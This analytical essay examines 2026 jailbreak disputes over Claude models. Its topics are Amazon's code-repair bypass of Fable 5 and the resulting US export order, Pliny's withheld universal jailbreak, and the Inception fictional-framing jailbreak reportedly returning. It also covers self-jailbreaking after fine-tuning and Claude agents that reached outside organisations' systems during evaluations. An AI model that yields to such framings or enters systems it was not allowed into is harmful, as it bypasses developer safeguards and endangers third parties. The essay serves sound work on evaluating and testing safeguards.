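*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is an example of better evidence. The researchers ran four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. The same five AI judges then re-examined every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. Such a test can compare models fairly on the broad definition, but it is less suited to the narrow one, because judging an answer harmful doesn't establish that an attacker couldn't have found it elsewhere.

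Based on what both sides made public, Pliny probably got at least one Claude model to answer after it had refused, since Anthropic's own description of the method implies this. That is enough to meet the broad definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic's denial that the outputs met the narrow definition is plausible, because posts meant to impress a general audience often contain alarming but generic text, but the denial rests on the company's private review of its own product.

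### The universal jailbreak that Pliny withheld

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but chose not to publish it. Such a jailbreak would be much more serious than the June screenshots and harder to dismiss as public information.

The claim that Pliny had a universal jailbreak is plausible. Before Fable 5's launch, the UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one in a brief test, although Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found one. The institute's successes against GPT-5.6 also make the claim more believable because they are evidence that universal jailbreaks exist, but they don't show that Pliny had one.

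There are good reasons to withhold a working technique. Publishing it would give it to attackers and the developer at the same time, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they have found. But withholding the technique also prevents anyone else from checking the claim.

A trusted tester could check how broadly the jailbreak works without making the technique public. The tester would choose the forbidden requests, so that Pliny couldn't pick easy ones, and experts would grade the answers. If the jailbreak worked on all of 30 randomly drawn requests, it would very likely be broad, because a technique that works 90% of the time would succeed 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042). The parties would first have to agree on the range of requests, because a technique could work on every request in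 one field and still fail in another. Anthropic's bounty programme tests for universal jailbreaks with questions about biology, whereas its 12 June statement refers to a wide range of cyber capabilities.

There appears to be no public record of such a test, or of a developer confirming or refuting the claim. This absence is hard to interpret because Anthropic forbids participants in its bounty programme to disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. A real jailbreak reported through the programme could therefore leave as little public trace as one that never worked.

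## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the US order to suspend it

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after launching it. The US government had just barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed one of the model's safeguards. The company described Amazon's finding as narrow and mostly harmless, while officials treated it as a threat to national security. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter.

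Amazon's report doesn't appear to be public, which makes the dispute hard to judge. The two most detailed descriptions come from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic sent a copy. Both wanted the government to lift the order. Bloomberg obtained the letter that imposed the restrictions, but the letter doesn't explain why they were necessary. The government's reasons are known mostly from unnamed officials and a post on X by David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology.

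### What Amazon's researchers found

Moussouris describes the test in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the blog of Luta Security, the company she runs. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but carried out an ordinary request to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps.

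Those scripts are the most sensitive part of the output. Programmers usually test a security repair by checking that an attack which worked on the old code fails on the new code, so the test can come close to being an attack itself. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Moussouris said that people could turn the scripts into "proof of concept code", which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable. Neither her blog post nor Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions this, but on 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

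The two descriptions leave it unclear how much of the work the model did. Moussouris emphasises the manual steps, whereas Anthropic says the model produced the one demonstration. The difference matters because a technique that needs a skilled person at every stage is much less useful to an amateur.

The test code also limits what the report can establish. Using known and planted flaws let researchers check the model's findings, but weaker models can find many of these flaws too, and descriptions of the catalogued ones may have been in the model's training data. The test is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards responded differently to two requests for much the same information, but it offers little evidence of how well the model would have found unknown flaws in difficult code.

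### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic. In *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune, Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe a dispute over Mythos, the less restricted line of models that Anthropic gives only to selected organisations. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's report may have given some officials an opportunity to do something they already wanted to do.

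A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the launch on 9 June and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amazon's researchers found the bypass within two days, and Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that, according to Politico's source, the government had asked the company for feedback. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it. Deliberate sabotage seems unlikely, because Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had a lot to lose from a shutdown.

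On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, two sources told Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and added that other companies' models worried him too. The Financial Times reported instead that Jassy had raised only broader concerns about AI. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, but doesn't report what they had found, if anything.

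Accounts of 12 June also differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. The company received the formal letter at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

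Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

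Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Members of Congress sent Lutnick questions on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one. Such a review would have given other agencies' experts a chance to check Amazon's finding before the government acted on it.

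### Anthropic's case and the government's

Anthropic argued that the technique unlocked one kind of behaviour and little else. Before the launch, its own staff, two governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company also said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, defenders do this kind of work every day, and other models could do it too.

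On 30 June Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. It also said that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

The comparison is Anthropic's best argument because it addresses uplift directly. Moussouris, who had read the report, agrees that other leading models would find the same flaws. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and nobody can repeat it without the code that Amazon used.

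*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. They wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper, so they could vouch for what other models can do but not for what Fable 5 had done, which makes the number of signatures less impressive.

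Anthropic also warned that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. The warning overstated the immediate effect, because an administration official told Axios that models below Mythos's level were not a national security threat. It was more accurate for the next generation of models. The same official said that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners.

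The government's case rests on Anthropic's own view that Mythos-class models are too dangerous to release without restrictions. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos, so only its safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. On this view, a gap in those safeguards is serious regardless of what people first use it to obtain. Sacks wrote that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

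The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposed the order, illustrates this argument in *The Once and Future Fable* with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The worrying part is that it got out. He accepts this reasoning for many safety failures but thinks nothing went wrong in this case. The reasoning is sound in general, but officials also needed evidence that the gap in the safeguards could give users access to the model's dangerous abilities, and they offered none in public to justify the order.

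Officials also gave other reasons, some of which had nothing to do with the bypass. One official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security. No change to Fable 5 could have met that condition. Others complained that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on testing advanced models, although compliance was voluntary. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access, but Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

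The order also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. Mowshowitz points out that a hole in Fable 5's filters is no reason to take Mythos 5 away from those partners. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, questioned whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic motivated the decision, though he thinks export limits on advanced models may sometimes be justified. The government was already in a dispute with the company over military use of its models. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

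### Whether Anthropic refused an easy repair

In an account published on 13 June, Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and would like to lift them once Anthropic fixed the bypass. He added that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved".

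Amodei almost certainly refused to withdraw the model immediately. Politico reported that he argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow, and that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Anthropic doesn't say it offered to take Fable 5 down before the letter arrived.

The evidence that he refused to repair anything is much weaker. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says that Anthropic's opening position was to do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve it. If the deadline was 90 minutes, Anthropic had no time to train and test a new classifier. It could perhaps have blocked all code-repair requests within hours, but that would have removed one of the main things programmers use the model for. But the company can't claim complete ignorance, because Amazon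 had told it about the technique.

Whether the repair was easy depends on what officials wanted. Blocking the reported technique was feasible, and Anthropic later did it with the government's help. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Sacks's description is reasonably accurate if officials wanted only the technique blocked, but plainly wrong if they wanted guardrails of that kind.

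Even some people who found the government's evidence weak criticised how Anthropic handled the request. Mowshowitz argues that the company should have taken the model down first and argued afterwards, partly to set a precedent for when the government has a better reason. A commentary in Lawfare called Anthropic's dismissive public statement unwise, given the White House's already low opinion of the company. These criticisms of Anthropic's tactics are fair, but they are irrelevant to how dangerous the bypass was.

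### Moussouris's review and her ties to Anthropic

Moussouris called the order "misguided". She said that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse at defensive work. She is well qualified to judge because she co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

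Moussouris's main precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and eventually won exemptions for defenders. The case shows that a control aimed at attackers can accidentally restrict defenders, but it does not show that every control on a hacking tool must do so.

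Reports differ on Moussouris's relationship with Anthropic. Axios wrote that the company "enlisted" her, which could suggest that she was working for it, and that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Moussouris says that Anthropic shared the paper with her privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company isn't paying her (quoted in Willison 2026). These accounts are compatible if "enlisted" means only that Anthropic asked her for a review, and nothing else in the reporting suggests that it hired her. She was an unpaid outside reviewer, but Anthropic chose her and was her only source for the paper.

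Kahn understood Axios to suggest that Moussouris's involvement might have helped bring about the export controls. Axios's chronology doesn't support this, since it places her recruitment after the models went offline. Her post doesn't make clear whether she received the paper before the order. Her comments in Axios appeared on 13 June, the day after the order, so officials couldn't have been reacting to them.

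Her political views have no bearing on what the model did, but how Anthropic chose her matters a little, because a company seeking an outside opinion is likely to ask someone who will probably agree with it. A second reviewer chosen by the government, or by both sides, would have made her findings harder to dismiss. But Anthropic's later statement matches her account on the basic facts, and neither Amazon nor the government appears to have disputed it in public.

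Her claim that the technique was "not a guardrail bypass" is less convincing. She had told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails", and on 30 June Anthropic itself described their method as a way of bypassing its safeguards. Fable 5 refused one request and then gave much the same information in response to another, which is a jailbreak on the broad definition, even if nothing dangerous came of it.

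### Whether a filter would also block defenders

Moussouris mainly argues that the request worked because it was defensive. The maintainer of an open-source program and a criminal who has downloaded it can send the same words with the same code. A filter that checks only the words and code must block both or neither.

Even if a filter could detect some sign of the sender's purpose, most of the requests it blocked would come from defenders, because they far outnumber attackers. If one repair request in 10,000 came from an attacker, a filter that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would block about 100 legitimate requests for every one from an attacker.

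Moussouris's argument is weaker against safeguards that use more information. Anthropic could let the model repair code but block any output that demonstrates an attack. Defenders would keep the repairs but lose some useful tests, which Moussouris considers an essential part of the work. Anthropic could also monitor accounts for users who ask for repairs to many unrelated programs and never seem to maintain any of them, though some honest researchers would look like that too. Or it could check who its users are and give vetted defenders a less restricted model, as it does with Mythos 5. Moussouris replies that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, and those that most need help are probably among them.

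Anthropic had already decided to block many defenders before Amazon's report. Fable 5 refused routine defensive work when it refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers exposed an inconsistency in the safeguards, which blocked a request to find flaws but allowed a request that can't succeed without finding them. Anthropic could have fixed this by blocking both requests or by allowing both. Moussouris's argument is in effect a case for allowing both.

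Anthropic chose to block more, so its new classifier interrupts more harmless coding work, as the company concedes. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that she had predicted this. She was right that more harmless work would be interrupted, but neither she nor Anthropic says how much, so the effect could be anything from an occasional annoyance to the loss of much of the tool's value for security work. She was wrong if she meant that nobody could block the technique, since the classifier nearly always does. She may instead have meant that any block would do more harm than good, which can't be judged without knowing how much harmless work is interrupted.

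How much the patch helps or harms also depends on the fallback to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. For flaws that easy to find, attackers and defenders can presumably still get a useful answer, and the patch mainly changes which model gives it. The patch matters only where Fable 5 would have found a flaw that Opus 4.8 misses, and there it hinders defenders as much as attackers.

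### What a repair reveals

The best reply to Moussouris is that an innocent purpose doesn't limit what someone can do with the output. As Kahn explains, the model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses. Anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see what changed. An attacker repairs only a private copy, so everyone else keeps running the flawed version until its maintainers find the problem.

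Anthropic had already accepted this reasoning when it designed the filters. It lists finding security vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers block, although it recognises that the purpose may be defensive. By that standard, Fable 5 should not have given the researchers what it did. Moussouris's description of the result as "the model working as intended" therefore can't be quite right, although the model did what a defender would want.

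However, the reply doesn't show that Fable 5 made anyone more dangerous. Opus 4.8's repairs reveal flaws in the same way, and the government left Opus 4.8 on sale. The added danger depends on whether an attacker could learn something from Fable 5's repairs that weaker models would have missed.

Mowshowitz thinks the gain would be small. In his view, Mythos stands out because it can find flaws and combine them into a complete attack without help. Someone who has to work backwards from a repair and build the attack by hand gets little more than other models already offer.

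This probably underrates the value of finding the flaw. Herrera and Nolan say Mythos can find unknown flaws in open-source code that experts have examined for decades. If a repair request led the model to use that ability, an attacker would have the rarest part of the work done and could use another model for some of the rest. Anthropic's own comparison supports this, at least for one simple case, since every model it tried could write the exploit once the flaw was known.

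Defenders could use the same discoveries, and Moussouris argues that they gain when they find the flaws attackers find and fix them faster. The argument is most persuasive for organisations that maintain their own code and can update it quickly. It is less persuasive for old equipment and neglected software, where a flaw may stay unfixed for years after its discovery.

Mowshowitz suggests an experiment that could settle most of the dispute. It would use real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the software, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models. If the people using Fable 5 did clearly better, that would show the government was right to worry. The test would need several programs and repeated attempts, because a single success could be luck.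 There appears to be no published result from such an experiment, and Amazon's test can't substitute for it, because weaker models could already find the flaws it used.

### What changed before access returned

Mythos 5 returned first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in a letter of 26 June, cited "significant progress" in the talks and let a list of named organisations use the model without a licence. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but returning it first makes sense if the government was concerned about who had access.

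On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (roughly, the risk that they reach the wrong people) but gives no test results. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick acted after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactive work on security problems.

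Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon and others. Of the changes it announced, only the new classifier altered how Fable 5 handles the request in Amazon's report.

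The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says the center's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If that includes the old safeguards, as the wording implies, the government's testers thought highly of the version that the government had forced off the market. In that case, the new classifier is very unlikely to be what made Fable 5 safe enough to sell. But Anthropic gives only a one-sentence summary of the testers' view, which may omit reservations they had about the old version.

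The agreement settled the political question, at least for a time. Officials could point to a repair and a list of commitments, and Anthropic could sell its model again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the agreement a "fragile truce". A source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios in mid-June that if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible, the solution might simply be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". If officials did demand guardrails that nobody could bypass, they accepted less than that, because Anthropic still expects people to find more jailbreaks.

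Nobody has shown publicly whether Fable 5 would have revealed flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find if it had been asked to repair difficult code. The new classifier makes this question less urgent for the one technique Amazon reported, but Anthropic hasn't said how well the classifier stops variants of that technique.

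## The Inception jailbreak, marked resolved and later reported working again

Amazon's bypass involved one model, and Anthropic had a new filter for it within three weeks. A jailbreak called Inception reportedly worked on eight companies' chatbots in early 2025. The man who found it says that Anthropic marked it resolved, and that the same prompts worked on Claude again in November 2026.

### What made the flaw "systemic"

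The main public record from 2025 is *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), a note from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). The center is part of Carnegie Mellon University, and it passes vulnerability reports to vendors and publishes advisories. The note credits Inception to the researcher Dave Kuszmar and the other jailbreak to Jacob Liddle. Inception gets the model to imagine a fictional setting in which its safeguards don't apply. Liddle's jailbreak starts by asking the model how it should not reply.

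CERT/CC called the jailbreaks systemic because nearly identical wording worked on many products. It listed ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral as vulnerable to Inception, and all but Meta AI as vulnerable to Liddle's technique. This is good evidence that the products share a weakness, probably because the companies train their models in similar ways. The guest on a September 2026 podcast, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, also described jailbreaks that people found on small open models and that then worked on the most advanced systems.

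But when critics call a safeguard's failure systemic, they usually mean that many techniques would work on each product. One technique that works on many products doesn't establish this, since eight companies could share a single weakness. The note offers some support for the broader claim. It says the jailbreaks opened up topics from drugs and weapons to phishing and malware, which would make them close to universal, but it gives no success rates.

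CERT/CC also described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", but said their systemic nature raised the risk. It rated the severity only in words, leaving every severity score blank in the machine-readable version of the note.

### What the vendors said

CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025 and last revised it four days later. Most of the vendors had had 50 days' notice.

| Vendor | Date of notice (2025) | Days before publication | Status for Inception | Status for the other jailbreak | Statement |
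|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected | Unknown | 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

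Microsoft has no entry, although the note lists its Copilot as affected.

The note also says that various vendors have provided statements and "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". But the vendors' entries include only one statement, from DeepSeek, which promised improvement without reporting any particular change. Other vendors may have told CERT/CC or the finders privately about changes, but the note is not evidence that Anthropic, in particular, had repaired anything by then.

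DeepSeek's reply suggests that the report included an example in which its model seemed to reveal "internal parameters" and a system prompt. After internal discussions, DeepSeek concluded that the model had hallucinated, or made up, these details and that no information had leaked. It therefore considered the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability".

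Chatbots readily invent system prompts, but DeepSeek can compare the supposed leak with the real one. An outsider could make a rougher check by asking for the prompt in many separate conversations. The wording should stay nearly the same if the prompt is real, and will usually vary if it is invented.

The rest of DeepSeek's reasoning is weaker. A model can give out forbidden instructions without leaking anything, and by calling the report a jailbreak, DeepSeek more or less concedes that its model gave them out. A "traditional" weakness can also be "systemic", since an old weakness can exist in every product on the market. DeepSeek seems to have meant that a vulnerability note shouldn't cover jailbreaks. That would explain its "not affected" status, which contradicts CERT/CC's own list of affected products and shouldn't be read as a finding that Inception failed on DeepSeek.

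### The retest before Anthropic's stock market listing

The claim that Inception works again reached a wider audience through *Anthropic* (2026), which the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr posted on 5 December under the byline "newsbot". It draws on a researcher's account in IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers. In July the researcher had described seven ways of jailbreaking large language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market listing, he tried Inception again and found Claude vulnerable to the same prompts. He says the company didn't answer his messages.

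The researcher is almost certainly Kuszmar. iGuRu.gr links to a Spectrum article, and an aggregator's summary, AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), attributes that article to him and dates it to 14 July 2026. So "July" is July 2026, more than a year after the CERT/CC note. The article can't have described a November test when first published, so the newer claims must come from an update or a later piece. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the listing to 19 November, which puts the retest in the middle of that month, some 20 months after CERT/CC notified Anthropic.

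Kuszmar has found other jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reported on Time Bandit, an earlier ChatGPT jailbreak that relied on questions about historical periods and that he also took to CERT/CC. His newsletter's entry in *Research, Analysis, and Opinions on AI and LLMs*, a directory from the publishing platform Ghost, credits him with two more, 1899 and Severance. He wants companies to slow deployment and be more open until large-scale safety research has been done. iGuRu.gr describes people at CERT/CC as his collaborators on the July findings, but nothing suggests that they took part in the retest, so its result rests on his word.

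It isn't clear which version of Claude he tested on either occasion, whether he used Anthropic's app or its API, or how many times he ran the prompts in November. It's also unclear when Anthropic marked the reports resolved. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied in public.

If his account is right, the repair failed the simplest test of a patch, which is to send the reported input again. Anthropic can't argue that identical prompts are a different jailbreak, as OpenAI could when Mindgard used altered wording to get forbidden pictures from ChatGPT.

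Kuszmar argues that even the most basic blacklist would have stopped them. That is true of exact copies, but changing a word or two defeats a blacklist, so Anthropic may have had good reason not to use one. A fairer criticism is that any broader repair should also have covered the original wording.

### Why the same prompts could work again

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic never repaired the flaw. Organisations sometimes mark reports "resolved" when they are duplicates or when they have decided not to act on them. A member of staff could also have closed the report by mistake, after retrying the prompts only once or twice and seeing only refusals. In that case, the jailbreak could have worked at any point since for someone who kept trying.

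A repair could also have covered only some of Anthropic's models, since companies often keep older models available after releasing new ones. In October, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* that the news site Transformer had jailbroken Claude after a long exchange and obtained an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. The model was Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic was selling in June. A reader who saw only the headline would not know whether Anthropic's newest model had the same weakness.

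Even the person running the test can be unsure which model answered. If Anthropic was still passing flagged requests to an older model in November, as it did when it launched Fable 5, Kuszmar may have received an answer from the older model after choosing a newer one. His transcripts should include a notice if that happened.

The explanation with the widest implications is that Anthropic repaired the flaw but the repair did not carry over to a newer model. Whether a repair survives depends on where the developer made it. The developer can attach an existing classifier to the next model, although it may need adjusting. If the repair was made through refusal training, the developer has to repeat that training on the new model, and it has to work as well as before.

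Later training can also undo a repair that the developer did include. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, quotes the abstract of a paper whose researchers found that several open models became more willing to carry out harmful requests after further training on harmless maths or coding problems. In their reasoning, the models assumed an innocent purpose that nobody had mentioned, which the researchers call self-jailbreaking. Asked for a plan to steal a shop's credit card data, for example, a model might assume that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. Inception gives the model a fictional excuse, so a model that has become readier to accept excuses would plausibly be more vulnerable to it, though the abstract doesn't mention such a test.

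The same researchers found that including a small amount of safety material in the training data prevented the problem. Anthropic presumably includes far more, so although self-jailbreaking could make a repair disappear, that doesn't establish that it happened to Claude.

A newer commercial model can be worse at refusing than its predecessor. In its coverage of the CERT/CC note, The Hacker News reported a test by the security company SplxAI in which GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI had kept the system prompt the same, so the difference came from the model. GPT-5.1 likewise gave more harmful answers than GPT-5 when Stamatis and colleagues reran the prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Neither result concerns a specific repair.

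Small losses add up over several releases. If each new model keeps a given repair with probability r, and the releases are independent, the chance that the repair survives k releases in a row is

r^k.

With r at 90% and six releases, it is about 53%. By the same formula, a developer that has repaired 200 jailbreaks and has a 99% chance of keeping each repair at the next release has only a 13% chance of keeping them all (0.99^200 ≈ 0.134). These rates are invented, and real losses probably come in clusters, because a change in training that weakens one repair is likely to weaken similar ones. Still, even a careful developer should expect some old jailbreaks to return, so a single lost repair is weak evidence of carelessness.

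Fixed bugs can also return in ordinary software, so programmers write a regression test for each one and rerun all the tests before every release. An AI developer could do the same with reported jailbreaks, trying each one many times because the model's answers vary. If Inception had come back with a 10% success rate, 30 tries would have had about a 96% chance of catching it. The tests are quick, but the repairs may not be. The Hacker News cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave staff and outside groups less than a week for safety checks before it released its o3 model. A developer on a schedule like that might find that an old jailbreak works again and release the model anyway.

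Finally, Anthropic may have decided that the output was not harmful enough to matter. It says that some jailbreaks unblock only minor undesirable behaviour, and it told SecurityWeek in June that Pliny's outputs from Fable 5 did not amount to a real jailbreak. CERT/CC's "low severity" assessment would support this decision. But according to iGuRu.gr, the models in Kuszmar's tests gave recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Petrol bomb recipes are easy to find elsewhere. How much the other answers matter depends on how detailed and accurate they were, and on whether they came from Claude. "Resolved" would also be a misleading label for a report that Anthropic had judged harmless.

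Most likely, either a newer model lost the repair or "resolved" never meant repaired. Claude went through a good deal of training between early 2025 and late 2026, and a repair could have been lost at many points. But the only evidence of a repair is Kuszmar's report that the jailbreak was marked "resolved".

### What would separate the explanations

Running the original prompts on several Claude models would distinguish between most of these explanations, as long as each model ran with the safeguards it had at the time.

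| Explanation | Repaired model, just after Anthropic closed the report | Other Claude models on sale then | Model that answered in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch never worked | Harmful answers | Probably harmful answers | Harmful answers |
| The patch covered only one model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, if it lacked the patch |
| A newer model lost the repair | Refusals | Refusals | Harmful answers |
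| The output was below the threshold | Answers that experts grade as minor | The same | The same |

Only Anthropic could run the full comparison, because outsiders lose access to a model when the company retires it. Anthropic would need stored copies of the old models and their filters. Kuszmar could fill in part of the table if he kept dated transcripts from 2025 and tried the prompts again soon after Anthropic closed the reports.

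Some of the evidence would take almost no effort to produce. Kuszmar could publish the message in which Anthropic marked the jailbreaks resolved, with its date and any description of what the company had changed. Anthropic could explain what it meant by "resolved." It could also look up his session from November, but if the 30-day limit on keeping Fable 5 traffic also covers the model he used, the record will be gone by about 19 December.

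### The link to agents that entered outside systems

According to iGuRu.gr, Kuszmar also connects the unanswered reports with incidents in which Claude agents got into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic disclosed these incidents on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had started looking for such incidents after OpenAI announced on 21 July that several of its own models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

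The recent escapes don't appear to have involved a jailbreak, because hacking was the assigned task. CyberScoop says they happened during tests of cybersecurity ability with the guardrails off. If so, a perfect repair of Inception would have made no difference.

Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* that Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four, which suggests a fault in how the partner isolated its test environments. A model should also stop when it detects that it has reached a real company's network.

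A looser connection is possible. Inception works by persuading a model that a request belongs to a story. If the agents thought real systems were part of the exercise, they made a similar mistake, and training that helped with one might help with the other. The transcripts of the incidents would show whether the agents reasoned this way. In the future, someone who can reliably jailbreak an agent could also direct it at outside systems on purpose. But that would be a new kind of incident, and it gives no reason to think that answering Kuszmar's messages would have prevented the ones Anthropic disclosed.

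## How a repair is tested

The dispute over Inception rests on Kuszmar's word that the jailbreak works again and on a label, "resolved", that Anthropic hasn't explained. Better evidence can come from tests like those run by developers, researchers and government agencies, in which someone attacks a safeguard under known conditions and counts the attacks that succeed.

A jailbreak test checks a repair only if somebody attacks the system again after the change, ideally in ways the developer hasn't seen. Most published tests include only one round of attacks. This can show that a safeguard had a fault, but the public then has to take the developer's word that the fault is gone.

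### Anthropic's public challenge

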